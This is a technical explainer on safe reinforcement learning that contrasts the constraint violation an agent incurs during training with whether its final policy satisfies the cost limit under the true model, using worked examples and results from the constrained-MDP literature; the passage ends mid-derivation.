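# Constraint Violation During Training and Constraint Satisfaction Under the True Model

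## Learning under a constraint

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behavior to score higher. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. In a standard exercise, a small simulated robot has to reach a goal in a room while staying out of several hazards, which are circular patches of floor. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes a version built at OpenAI in which each attempt lasts 1,000 time steps, each step spent in a hazard counts as one unsafe event, and the target is an average of at most 25 unsafe events per attempt.

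The robot begins with no knowledge of driving or of hazards. Suppose that it averages 60 unsafe steps per attempt over its first thousand attempts, and that after ten thousand attempts (the length of training that Ray and colleagues gave their simpler robots) its driving has settled at an average of 20. The finished behavior meets the target, but the first thousand attempts alone contained 60,000 unsafe steps. Whether the robot was safe depends on whether one adds up the harm over all of training or examines the behavior that training produced, and these two measures can give different results.

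The sixty thousand steps harmed nobody because they took place in a simulator. But Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world, because good simulators of complex systems, especially people, are hard to build. An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes try something dangerous, and outside a simulator the damage is real even if the agent is still learning.

### The constrained problem

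A *state* is the situation at one time step, such as a robot's position and speed. An *action* is what the agent does in that state. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish. At every step the environment returns two numbers, a *reward* that measures progress on the task and a *cost* that records unsafe or unwanted events. The *limit* is the largest expected cost per episode that the designer allows.

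Ray and colleagues object to subtracting a penalty for hazards from the reward because, although this leaves a single number to maximize, nobody can work out the right penalty before running the algorithm. The agent learns to drive through hazards if the penalty is small and may learn nothing if it is severe. A limit is also closer to how people usually think about safety, since there tends to be a level below which further reductions no longer make a system meaningfully safer.

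A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, combines these pieces:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi, M^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, M^*) \le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $d$ is the limit, and $M^*$ is the *true model*, meaning the actual transition probabilities and costs of the environment in which the constraint must hold. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. "Markov" means that this chance depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The quantity $J_c(\pi, M)$ is the expected cost of an episode when policy $\pi$ runs in an environment that behaves according to model $M$:

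$$J_c(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $c$ is the cost function, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all the ways an episode could go, each weighted by its probability. $J_r$ is the same expression with the reward in place of the cost. A policy with $J_c(\pi, M^*) \le d$ is *feasible*. Some papers have several costs, each with its own limit, and some weight later steps less than earlier ones, but the structure is the same.

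Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference for the formalism, though parts of the mathematics are older. It treats a single controller with several objectives, which minimizes one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others. The motivating problems came largely from telecommunications. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, where a user could contract for bounds on delay and on the share of data lost. Safe reinforcement learning adopted the framework, but maximizes a reward instead of minimizing a cost. Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the field's standard formalism, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls constrained Markov decision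 processes (CMDPs) the prevalent approach.

### One policy, two expected costs

The model appears in $J_c(\pi, M)$ because a policy has an expected cost only in a particular environment. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, make this explicit by writing expected cost as a sum over states and actions, where each term is how often the agent can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$, multiplied by the cost of doing so. The policy and the transition probabilities determine how often each pair comes up. An agent that knows the cost of every hazard exactly can therefore still misjudge the expected cost of its policy if it is wrong about where its actions will take it.

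Suppose a robot drives fast past the edge of a hazard. On the real floor, its wheels slip in 30% of episodes, and each slip leaves it stuck in the hazard for 100 steps. The expected cost is 0.3 × 100 = 30, which is over the limit of 25. The robot isn't given the true slip rate and has to estimate it from its own drives. If it has slipped twice in ten drives, it may estimate the slip rate at 20% and the expected cost at 20, which is within the limit. Such a sample is not unusual, since ten drives produce two or fewer slips about 38% of the time.

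The agent's estimate of the true model, built from data, is its *learned model*, written $\hat{M}$ here. In the example, $J_c(\pi, \hat{M}) = 20$ and $J_c(\pi, M^*) = 30$ for the same policy. Many learned models can fit the same data, and a policy that satisfies the constraint in one may violate it in another. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car that must get past a set of tires. A single policy, simulated in several plausible models of the car's dynamics, breaks the constraint in one of them. Whether the policy is feasible depends only on its cost under the true dynamics.

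### Why the best policy may be random

An ordinary Markov decision process, with a reward and no constraint, always has a deterministic optimal policy, at least when the numbers of states and actions are finite. With a limit on cost, the best policy may have to be randomized.

Suppose the robot chooses once per episode between two routes. The shortcut through the hazards has a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, while the detour has a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. The limit is again 25. Always taking the shortcut breaks the limit, so the only feasible deterministic policy is to take the detour every time, for a reward of 4. If the robot instead takes the shortcut with probability $q$, its expected reward is $4 + 6q$ and its expected cost is $50q$. The expected cost stays within the limit up to $q = 1/2$, where the expected reward is 7, higher than that of any feasible deterministic policy.

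Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement learning theorist, works through a similar case in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). He adds that ruling out randomness can, at worst, reduce the value achieved by as much as the difference between the best policy and the worst. The two-route example has only one constraint, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect random policies with problems that have multiple constraints. Little randomness is needed, though. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (*Operations Research*) proves that, for long-run average rewards and costs, some optimal policy randomizes in at most $K$ states when there are $K$ constraints.

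The same example shows why a penalty cannot simply replace the limit, even when the designer has found the right penalty. Suppose the robot maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It always takes the shortcut when $\lambda$ is below 0.12 and always takes the detour when $\lambda$ is above 0.12. At exactly 0.12, both routes are worth 4, and so is every mixture of them. The coin flip then maximizes the penalized reward, but so does always taking the shortcut, which incurs twice the permitted cost. Szepesvári's post shows that, for CMDPs in general, the optimal $\lambda$ does not by itself determine the optimal policy.

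Engineers often dislike randomized policies. Szepesvári concedes that when a website or a car acts at random, its behavior is hard to account for if something goes wrong. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) note that real applications often demand deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability. Requiring a deterministic policy can lower the achievable reward, and it also makes the problem computationally harder. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Montenegro and colleagues train a policy with random noise in it and switch the noise off at the end, and they prove conditions under which the result converges to the best deterministic policy. The policy in use therefore differs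 from the noisy ones that incurred the constraint costs during training.

### An average over episodes

The coin-flipping robot is feasible because its expected cost is exactly 25, which is the limit. Half of its episodes have a cost of 0, and the other half have a cost of 50, double the limit. The constraint applies to the expected cost, an average over episodes, and does not limit the *realized* cost of any single episode.

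Bounding an average is natural for a telephone network, because a user sends many packets of data and cares about the overall loss rate, but it is less natural for a robot among people. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit.

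Tetteh and Fleming also found the pattern in trained agents. On a navigation task much like the one above, also with a limit of 25, they evaluated policies trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a well-known algorithm for CMDPs. Over three training runs, with 100 test episodes each, the mean cost was 19, but the worst tenth of the episodes averaged 139. They had turned off the randomness in the policy for these tests, so coin flips like those above cannot explain the spread, though the layout of the room did change between episodes. The agents also gave up a lot of reward to keep their mean cost low. They earned 2.9, while three other algorithms earned about 25 with mean costs around 50.

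A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still incur an arbitrarily large cost in a rare episode. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs a problem in which the best policy under an expected-cost limit of $B$ accumulates a cost of $B/(2\delta) + B$ with probability $\delta/2$, where $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small. With a limit of 25 and $\delta = 0.01$, the cost is 1,275 in one episode out of 200. This is possible because a cost of $B/(2\delta)$ that occurs with probability $\delta$ adds only $B/2$ to the expected cost, however small $\delta$ is.

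Some requirements call for a stricter constraint than a limit on expected cost. In an example from Kushwaha and colleagues, a single excessive torque can wreck a robot arm, so the constraint has to hold at every step. Researchers have studied constraints on single steps, on the probability of a bad episode, and on the average cost of the worst episodes. Most constrained methods still use the expected cost, so "safe" in their guarantees means safe on average.

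### The learning loop

If the true model $M^*$ were known and the problem were not too large, a computer could find the optimal policy without learning, using linear programming, a standard technique for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. A reinforcement learning agent does not know $M^*$ and has to learn about it by acting in it.

The agent learns in a loop. It chooses a policy using whatever data it has, runs that policy for one or more episodes, and records the states, actions, rewards and costs. It then updates either a model or the policy, depending on the algorithm, and starts again. Model-based algorithms, such as the one in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), use the records to refine an explicit learned model and plan with it. Model-free algorithms adjust the policy directly from the observed rewards and costs.

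A training run therefore produces a sequence of policies, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_K$. For their simpler robots, Ray and colleagues collected 30 episodes before each update, or roughly 330 policies over ten thousand episodes. Each policy has its own expected cost $J_c(\pi_k, M^*)$, which the agent never observes. It sees only the realized costs of 30 episodes, and their average may by chance fall on the opposite side of the limit from the expected cost.

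The CMDP defines what a good policy is but not what the agent may do while learning one, and researchers have set different requirements for this. Vignola and colleagues require $J_c(\pi_k, M^*) \le d$ for every policy the agent runs, from the first episode on. Wendl and colleagues require the same, arguing that an agent may perform its task badly while it learns but may not be unsafe. Efroni and colleagues set a weaker requirement. The agent may break the limit during training, provided that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so that the average violation per episode shrinks toward zero. Many practical algorithms offer an even weaker guarantee. Vignola and colleagues point out that these algorithms ensure safety only at convergence, once the policy has stopped changing.

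## The two quantities and how they are related

Anyone who calls a learning agent safe has chosen which of its policies to judge and which model to judge them by. The policies can be all those that the agent ran during training, or only the final one. The model can be the true model $M^*$ or the agent's learned model $\hat{M}$. The two choices are easy to confuse, because an agent in the middle of training usually has both a poor policy and a poor model. They give four different measurements:

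| | Expected cost under the true model | Expected cost under the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| All policies run in training | Training violation: the total by which these policies exceed the limit in the real environment | Whether each policy looked feasible when the agent chose it |
| The final policy | Whether the final policy keeps to the limit in the real environment | Whether the agent's own estimate puts the final policy within the limit |

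An agent can compute the quantities in the right-hand column but not those in the left-hand column. The bottom row describes the robot on the slippery floor, whose policy had an expected cost of 20 under its learned model and 30 under the true model.

OptCMDP, an algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, shows how much the two entries in the top row can differ. Before each episode, it finds the models that are statistically compatible with its data and looks for the best policy that stays within the limit in at least one of them. Every policy it runs is therefore feasible in some compatible model, and the total violation computed with those models would be zero. The total under the true transition probabilities is not zero, but Efroni and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, apart from logarithmic factors.

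Their theorem belongs to regret theory, the branch of learning theory that adds up a learner's shortfalls over all the episodes it plays, measured under the true model. Training violation and the feasibility of the final policy are therefore defined under the same model, but they apply to different policies. The learned model appears in neither definition, though its errors can affect both by leading an agent to run or return a policy that it wrongly takes to be feasible.

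### Two ways of adding up

Efroni and colleagues define two versions of the training total. In their setting the agent picks a new policy for every episode, so $K$ is the number of episodes as well as the number of policies. With a single constraint, the definitions are

$$\text{signed sum} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_c(\pi_k, M^*) - d\bigr),$$

$$\text{positive-part sum} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[J_c(\pi_k, M^*) - d\bigr]_+, \qquad [x]_+ = \max\{0, x\}.$$

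With several constraints, each quantity is the largest of the sums for the individual constraints. An episode whose expected cost is 8 above the limit adds 8 to both sums. An episode that is 8 below the limit subtracts 8 from the signed sum and leaves the positive-part sum unchanged. The signed sum therefore never exceeds the positive-part sum, so any upper bound on the positive-part sum is also an upper bound on the signed sum. The reverse does not hold, because a small signed sum can result from large violations offset by episodes below the limit.

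Both sums use expected costs, so neither includes the luck of individual episodes. The coin-flipping robot, whose expected cost is exactly the limit, adds nothing to either sum, although half of its episodes go 25 over. Over many episodes, the luck in the realized costs mostly averages out, so the total realized cost minus $K$ times the limit differs from the signed sum by an amount that is small relative to $K$. The positive-part sum has no such counterpart in the realized costs. The coin-flipping robot's realized excesses average 12.5 per episode, even though its positive-part sum is zero.

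The names vary from paper to paper. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) calls the signed sum weak regret and the positive-part sum strong regret. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (Germano, Stradi and colleagues, 2024) uses "cumulative constraint violation" for the signed sum. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for the signed sum and calls the positive-part sum "positive cumulative constraint violation". Many papers report *sublinear* violation, meaning a total that grows more slowly than the number of episodes, but a reader needs the definition to tell whether safe episodes could offset unsafe ones in that total.

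That is quite reasonable for some constraints. Germano and colleagues give the example of automated bidding for advertisements, where the constraint is a budget. An advertiser who overspends in one auction and underspends in the next has kept to the budget. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the opposite example of automated anesthesia, where a few severe breaches of a threshold can do irreversible harm. Overcautious doses afterwards do not help the patients already harmed. Only the positive-part sum makes sense for constraints like this one.

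### Three meanings of "final"

A paper that promises something about the policy at the end of training may mean any of three policies.

The *last policy*, which papers call the last iterate, is $\pi_K$, the policy in use when training stops. Müller and colleagues define an algorithm as having *last-iterate convergence* if the excess over the limit and the gap to the best achievable reward both shrink to zero as training goes on.

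The *mixture policy* picks one of the $K$ training policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Its expected cost is the average of theirs, so

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{mix}}, M^*) - d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_c(\pi_k, M^*) - d\bigr) = \frac{\text{signed sum}}{K}.$$

The mixture policy is feasible exactly when the signed sum is zero or negative. If the signed sum grows more slowly than $K$, any excess of the mixture policy shrinks toward zero. Theorists can therefore use this equation to derive a safety guarantee from a total that allows cancellation, but the guarantee is for a policy that still occasionally runs the worst training policies.

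However, few people deploy a mixture. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that it requires storing all past policies. One of their examples is a language model trained to be helpful subject to a limit on harmful responses. Deploying a mixture would mean keeping every intermediate version of the model and drawing one at random for each conversation.

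Averaging the policies' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, gives a single policy, but Tran and colleagues note that the guarantee does not apply to this policy. Suppose a robot's policy has one parameter, its steering angle, and there is a hazard straight ahead. One training policy steers 20 degrees left and another steers 20 degrees right. Both miss the hazard, and so does a mixture of them. Averaging their parameters gives an angle of zero, which sends the robot into the hazard every time.

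A *selected policy* is one chosen by a rule from the copies that engineers routinely save during training. For instance, the rule might pick the policy with the highest reward among those that tested within the cost limit. Test costs depend partly on luck, so this rule favors policies that were lucky in testing. Suppose that 300 saved policies all have an expected cost of 11 under a limit of 10, and that their average costs over a batch of test episodes follow a bell curve around 11 with a standard deviation of 1. About 48 of the 300 will test at or below 10, and the rule will choose one of those. Testing the chosen policy again on fresh episodes gives an unbiased estimate of its expected cost.

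### Three learners

Three invented learners show how these quantities can differ. Each trains for 1,000 episodes under a cost limit of 10, and the costs are expected costs under the true model.

| Learner | Cost per episode | Signed sum | Positive-part sum | Last policy | Mixture policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 for 100 episodes, then 8 | 200 | 2,000 | 8, feasible | 10.2, infeasible |
| B | 18 and 2 in turn | 0 | 4,000 | 2, feasible | 10, feasible |
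| C | 5 for 999 episodes, then 12 | −4,993 | 2 | 12, infeasible | 5.007, feasible |

Learner A learns successfully by trial and error. It exceeds the limit by 20 in each of its first 100 episodes, which gives a positive-part sum of 2,000, and then settles on a policy that is 2 below the limit. The 900 safe episodes reduce the signed sum by 1,800, leaving 200. Another 100 episodes with this policy would bring the signed sum to zero and make the mixture policy feasible, but the positive-part sum would still be 2,000 because the early violations would be unchanged. Stradi and colleagues say they use the positive-part sum because it doesn't let a learner make up for large early violations by playing very safe policies later.

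Learner B alternates between violating the limit and satisfying it, and never settles. Some widely used algorithms oscillate like this because they raise the penalty on cost after a violation and lower it once the policy is safe. Half of B's episodes are 8 above the limit and half are 8 below, so the signed sum is zero and the mixture policy's cost is exactly at the limit. The positive-part sum is 4,000, the largest of the three, and it grows by 8 every second episode for as long as B keeps training. B's last policy is feasible only because training stopped after an even number of episodes, and it would have had a cost of 18 if training had stopped after 999.

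Learner C stays within the limit for 999 episodes, and then its last update produces a policy with a cost of 12, which is slightly over the limit. Its positive-part sum is only 2, a thousandth of A's, but anyone who deploys the last policy will exceed the limit for as long as they use it.

Neither measurement therefore implies the other, since run A has a large training violation and a feasible last policy, while run C has a tiny violation and an infeasible last policy. Tran and colleagues likewise warn that the criteria in the literature are not interchangeable. How to respond depends partly on which policy one means to keep. Someone who knew the true costs could select a feasible policy in all three runs, but the mixture policy is feasible only in B and C.

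The one exception is a positive-part sum of exactly zero, which means that every policy the agent ran was feasible, including the last one. More generally, the last policy cannot exceed the limit by more than the positive-part sum, so C's total of 2 guarantees that its last policy has a cost of at most 12. When the total is in the thousands, this bound is too loose to be useful.

### From the total to the share of unsafe episodes

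Although the positive-part sum says little about any single policy, it does restrict how many policies can be unsafe. Müller and colleagues state the connection as follows. Fix a tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, and let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of episodes, out of $K$, whose expected cost exceeds the limit by at least $\varepsilon$. Each of them adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the positive-part sum, and no other episode can take anything off it, so

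$$\varepsilon N_\varepsilon \le \text{positive-part sum},$$

$$\frac{N_\varepsilon}{K} \le \frac{\text{positive-part sum}}{\varepsilon K}.$$

If the positive-part sum grows more slowly than $K$, the right-hand side goes to zero, and so does the share of episodes that exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. For learner B with $\varepsilon = 8$, the first line gives a bound of 4,000/8 = 500 such episodes, and the actual number is also 500. For learner A with $\varepsilon = 5$, the bound is 400 but the actual number is 100, because each of A's bad episodes exceeds the limit by four times $\varepsilon$.

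The argument does not work for the signed sum, because it relies on safe episodes not reducing the total. B's signed sum is zero after every even number of episodes, but half of its episodes exceed the limit by 8, however long it trains. Müller and colleagues note that algorithms with a guarantee only on the signed sum may be unsafe in half of their episodes.

The share falls faster when the positive-part sum grows more slowly. If the sum is at most a constant times $K^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ below 1, then the share is at most a constant times $K^{\alpha - 1}/\varepsilon$. OptCMDP has $\alpha = 1/2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound. Müller and colleagues prove $\alpha = 0.93$ for their own algorithm, which requires far less computation per episode. At that rate, halving the bound takes more than ten thousand times as many episodes. The theorem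 is pessimistic, and their algorithm did better in simulation, but a sublinear guarantee can evidently take a very long time to become useful.

So far an episode may exceed the limit by less than $\varepsilon$ without being counted. Müller and colleagues close this gap by training the agent against a limit stricter by $\varepsilon$. An episode can then exceed the real limit only if it exceeds the stricter one by more than $\varepsilon$, and the share of such episodes goes to zero by the same argument. They let $\varepsilon$ shrink in proportion to $K^{(\alpha-1)/2}$. The bound on the share then shrinks at the same rate, since $K^{\alpha-1}$ divided by $K^{(\alpha-1)/2}$ is $K^{(\alpha-1)/2}$. With $\alpha = 1/2$, running sixteen times as many episodes halves both $\varepsilon$ and the bound on the share of unsafe episodes. The method requires that some policy meet the stricter limit.

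### Why the last policy can still be unsafe

When the positive-part sum is sublinear, the policy from a randomly chosen episode of a long training run very probably exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. But the last episode is not chosen at random, so it may be unsafe even if unsafe episodes are rare.

Suppose that a learner has a cost of 5 in every episode except those numbered with a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), where its cost is 12. After $K$ episodes, about $\sqrt{K}$ have been unsafe and the positive-part sum is about $2\sqrt{K}$, which is the same rate of growth as in the guarantee for OptCMDP. The share of unsafe episodes is 1% after 10,000 episodes and 0.1% after a million. But 10,000 and 1,000,000 are both perfect squares, so at either point the last policy has a cost of 12. Unsafe episodes keep occurring however long the learner trains.

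The general argument goes back to Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), who studied reward without constraints in *Unifying PAC and Regret*. They prove that any bound on total regret that keeps growing with the number of episodes, however slowly, is compatible with infinitely many mistakes, because the growth always leaves room for another. In their drug treatment example, an algorithm with the best possible regret bound could still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients, at longer and longer intervals.

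Some existing algorithms can make such late mistakes because of how they handle uncertainty. Many algorithms choose what to try using an uncertainty estimate for each action, and in some, such as UCRL2 and UCBVI, an action's estimate slowly widens while the agent doesn't take it. Dann and colleagues observe that these algorithms therefore try every action in every state infinitely often, including actions that turned out badly before. If training stops just after the algorithm has decided to retry a bad action, the last policy is bad.

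Dann and colleagues also object that totals do not distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. Learner A's total of 2,000 came from 100 episodes that were each 20 over the limit. A learner that was 2 over the limit in all 1,000 episodes would have the same positive-part sum, but it would have had no serious violation and would end with an infeasible policy. In medicine, Learner A's violations would correspond to rare severe complications, and the other learner's to frequent mild side effects.

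They fix this by counting mistakes of every size separately. An algorithm is *Uniform-PAC* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if, with high probability, the number of mistakes larger than $\varepsilon$ over an unlimited run stays below a fixed polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the problem, for all values of $\varepsilon$ at once. The learner that errs on perfect squares fails this test because it makes infinitely many mistakes of size 2. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to CMDPs by counting violations of the limit as well as shortfalls in reward. If only finitely many episodes exceed the limit by more than $\varepsilon$, every policy after the last of them exceeds it by at most $\varepsilon$. Since this is true for every $\varepsilon$, the excess converges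 to zero.

That guarantee covers last policies, but only in the long run. A bound on the number of mistakes does not limit when they happen, so someone who stops training after a given number of episodes cannot be sure that the final mistake has already happened. Being sure requires a theorem that gives a number of episodes after which the policy is good. Zuo and colleagues prove one for their algorithm, FlexDOME. After on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ episodes, its policy does not exceed the limit at all, and its reward is within a constant multiple of $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable.

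The training total can be large even when the last policy is good. Learner A could have run 10,000 episodes at a cost of 30, rather than 100 episodes, and still ended with the same policy. If the policies' excess converges to zero, so do its average over the run and the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount, but the total can still be any size. Zuo and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for the training total, showing that FlexDOME's positive-part sum stays nearly constant as the number of episodes grows. This theorem assumes that the algorithm's step size shrinks during training, while the one about the last policy assumes a fixed step size, chosen according to the accuracy wanted at the end.

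## Why exploration breaks the limit

Better algorithms can reduce training violation but cannot always remove it. An agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment cannot be sure of staying within the limit in its first episode, and a very small example can prove this.

In each episode, the agent chooses once between left and right. One action costs 1 and the other costs 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The limit on expected cost is 0.25. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent's first policy goes left. If left is the costly action, the expected cost is $q$, so the policy is feasible only if $q$ is at most 0.25. If right is the costly action, the expected cost is $1-q$, so the policy is feasible only if $q$ is at least 0.75. No value of $q$ meets both conditions. Since $q$ and $1-q$ add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so any first policy has an expected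 cost of at least twice the limit in one of the two environments.

Whichever action the agent takes in the first episode, the resulting cost identifies the free action. The agent can take that action from then on, so its final policy is perfect. If it began with a coin flip, its positive-part sum is 0.25 and never grows. A faster computer or a better planning method would not have avoided that 0.25, because the agent could learn which action was free only by acting.

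### When one trial is not enough

Real costs are usually noisy, so a single trial settles very little. Suppose an action costs 1 in some episodes and 0 in the others, and its expected cost is either 0.35 or 0.15. The agent has to find out on which side of 0.25 it lies, so its estimate must be accurate to within 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a sufficient number of trials. For costs between 0 and 1, the average of $n$ independent trials misses the true mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting $t = 0.1$ and requiring a probability of at most 5% gives

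$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.1^2} \approx 185.$$

If the action is the bad one, each trial exceeds the limit by 0.1 in expectation, so the 185 trials add 18.5 to the positive-part sum. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. For costs that are always exactly 0 or 1, about 65 trials would be enough, but they would still add 6.5 to the sum.

For an action that is $\Delta$ over the limit, the same formula gives about $1.84/\Delta^2$ trials, which add $1.84/\Delta$ to the total violation. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of trials and doubles the total violation. An action that is 0.01 over the limit takes about 18,400 trials to identify and adds 184, ten times as much as the action that is 0.1 over. Slightly unsafe actions can add more to the total violation than clearly unsafe ones because the agent takes longer to recognize them.

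The length of training caps this effect, since an action that is $\Delta$ over the limit can add at most $\Delta K$ to the total violation in $K$ episodes. The worst case is where the two bounds are equal, $\Delta K = 1.84/\Delta$, which gives $\Delta \approx 1.36/\sqrt{K}$ and a total of about $1.36\sqrt{K}$. So even in a problem with a single decision, the total can grow with the square root of the number of episodes, as in the guarantee for OptCMDP.

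An agent cannot drop the action for good after 185 trials either. The test may wrongly reject a good action in up to one run in twenty, and an agent that never tries it again loses its reward in every later episode. To do well in every environment, an agent has to keep retrying actions that look bad, though more and more rarely. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) proves a precise version of this for *bandits*, which are problems with one decision per round and no states. If an algorithm, in every such problem, takes each inferior action a number of times that grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds $T$, it must still take every inferior action, including the unsafe ones, at least on the order of $\log T$ times. For an action that has a cost of 0.35 under a limit of 0.25 and earns more than any safe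 action, the paper's formula gives a long-run minimum of about $40 \ln T$ trials. Every tenfold increase in $T$ adds about 93 trials and 9.3 units of violation.

Chen and colleagues also ran simulations using published results from a trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug, which reported effectiveness and infection rates at five doses. At 300 mg, the drug worked for 54% of patients, but 29% got infections. At 75 mg, the figures were 47% and 18%. With a limit of 21% on infections, 75 mg is the best safe dose, but an algorithm can learn this only by giving some simulated patients the more effective and more dangerous 300 mg dose. Chen and colleagues avoided a limit of 20%, which the 150 mg dose would have narrowly exceeded with its infection rate of 20.9%. With that limit, they expected an algorithm to need about 100,000 simulated patients, more than any ordinary drug trial enrolls, before it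 gave the 150 mg dose to fewer than about a third of them.

### Planning with the lowest plausible cost

In a full CMDP the agent has to estimate transition probabilities as well as costs, and it does so for many states at once. OptCMDP, the algorithm of Efroni and colleagues whose policies are always feasible in some model compatible with the data, repeats five steps in every episode:

1. For each step $h$ of the episode, state $s$ and action $a$, it looks up $n$, the number of earlier episodes in which the agent took $a$ in $s$ at step $h$. It averages the rewards and costs that followed and works out how often each next state came up.
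2. Around each of these estimates it places an interval whose width shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The intervals are wide enough that, with high probability, all of them contain the true values throughout training.
3. It plans with the highest reward and the lowest cost in each interval. It also chooses the transition probabilities, anywhere within their intervals, together with the policy. The result is the policy with the highest reward that stays within the limit under these favorable assumptions.
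4. The agent runs this policy for one episode.
5. The algorithm adds the new observations to its counts and averages.

Efroni and colleagues choose a policy and a model together by solving a linear program. Its variables are the probabilities that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$, takes action $a$ and ends up in state $s'$. The expected cost, the limit and the intervals for the transition probabilities are all linear in these variables.

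Step 3 relies on *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, which means acting as if the most favorable possibility that fits the data were true. This works well for rewards because the agent either collects the reward it hoped for or gets data that correct its guess. OptCMDP applies the same principle to costs by assuming that they are as low as the data allow. Before the first episode there are no data, so it assumes that every action has zero cost.

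OptCMDP is optimistic about cost to avoid ruling out the best policy. As long as the intervals contain the true values, a policy feasible under the true model is also feasible under the favorable assumptions, so the best feasible policy is always among the candidates. But some infeasible policies also look feasible. A limit matters only when breaking it would earn more reward, so policies just over the limit tend to earn more than the best policy within it. Among the policies that look feasible, OptCMDP picks the one with the highest estimated reward, and early in training that policy often breaks the limit.

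The action with an expected cost of 0.35 shows what happens as data accumulate. Suppose the agent also has a second action that it knows to be free but that earns less, and the limit is still 0.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the observed average cost of the first action be exactly 0.35, and let the interval extend $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ to either side, as Hoeffding's inequality allows at 95% confidence. (OptCMDP's own intervals are wider, because they all have to hold at once.)

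| Trials of the costly action | Lowest plausible cost | Probability of taking it | True expected cost of the policy | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 185 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 740 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 18,500 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.257 | 0.007 |

For the first 185 trials, the costly action seems to stay within the limit, so the policy takes it every time. After that, the policy has to mix in the free action, but takes it too rarely. At 740 trials the lowest plausible cost is 0.30, so taking the costly action in 83% of episodes seems to cost 0.25, when it really costs 0.29. Multiplying the number of trials by 25 cuts the excess to about a fifth or a little less. The excess never reaches zero, because the lowest plausible cost always stays a little below the true one. The agent had a safe action available from the start, but optimism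 made it break the limit in return for a better chance of finding the best policy.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2022) compared an algorithm that is optimistic about both reward and cost with one that is optimistic about reward but assumes the highest plausible cost. On small grid maps, where a rover had to reach a goal while mostly avoiding steep squares, the doubly optimistic algorithm found the best policy much sooner. The other took longer but stayed within the constraint while it learned. On a third map, where the agent could push a box into a corner and never get it out, both algorithms settled on a policy that was always safe but earned less reward than the best one.

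### Where the square root comes from

The proof of OptCMDP's guarantee starts from the fact that each policy looked feasible when the algorithm chose it. Write $\tilde{M}_k$ for the favorable model in episode $k$, including its low costs. Since $J_c(\pi_k, \tilde{M}_k) \le d$,

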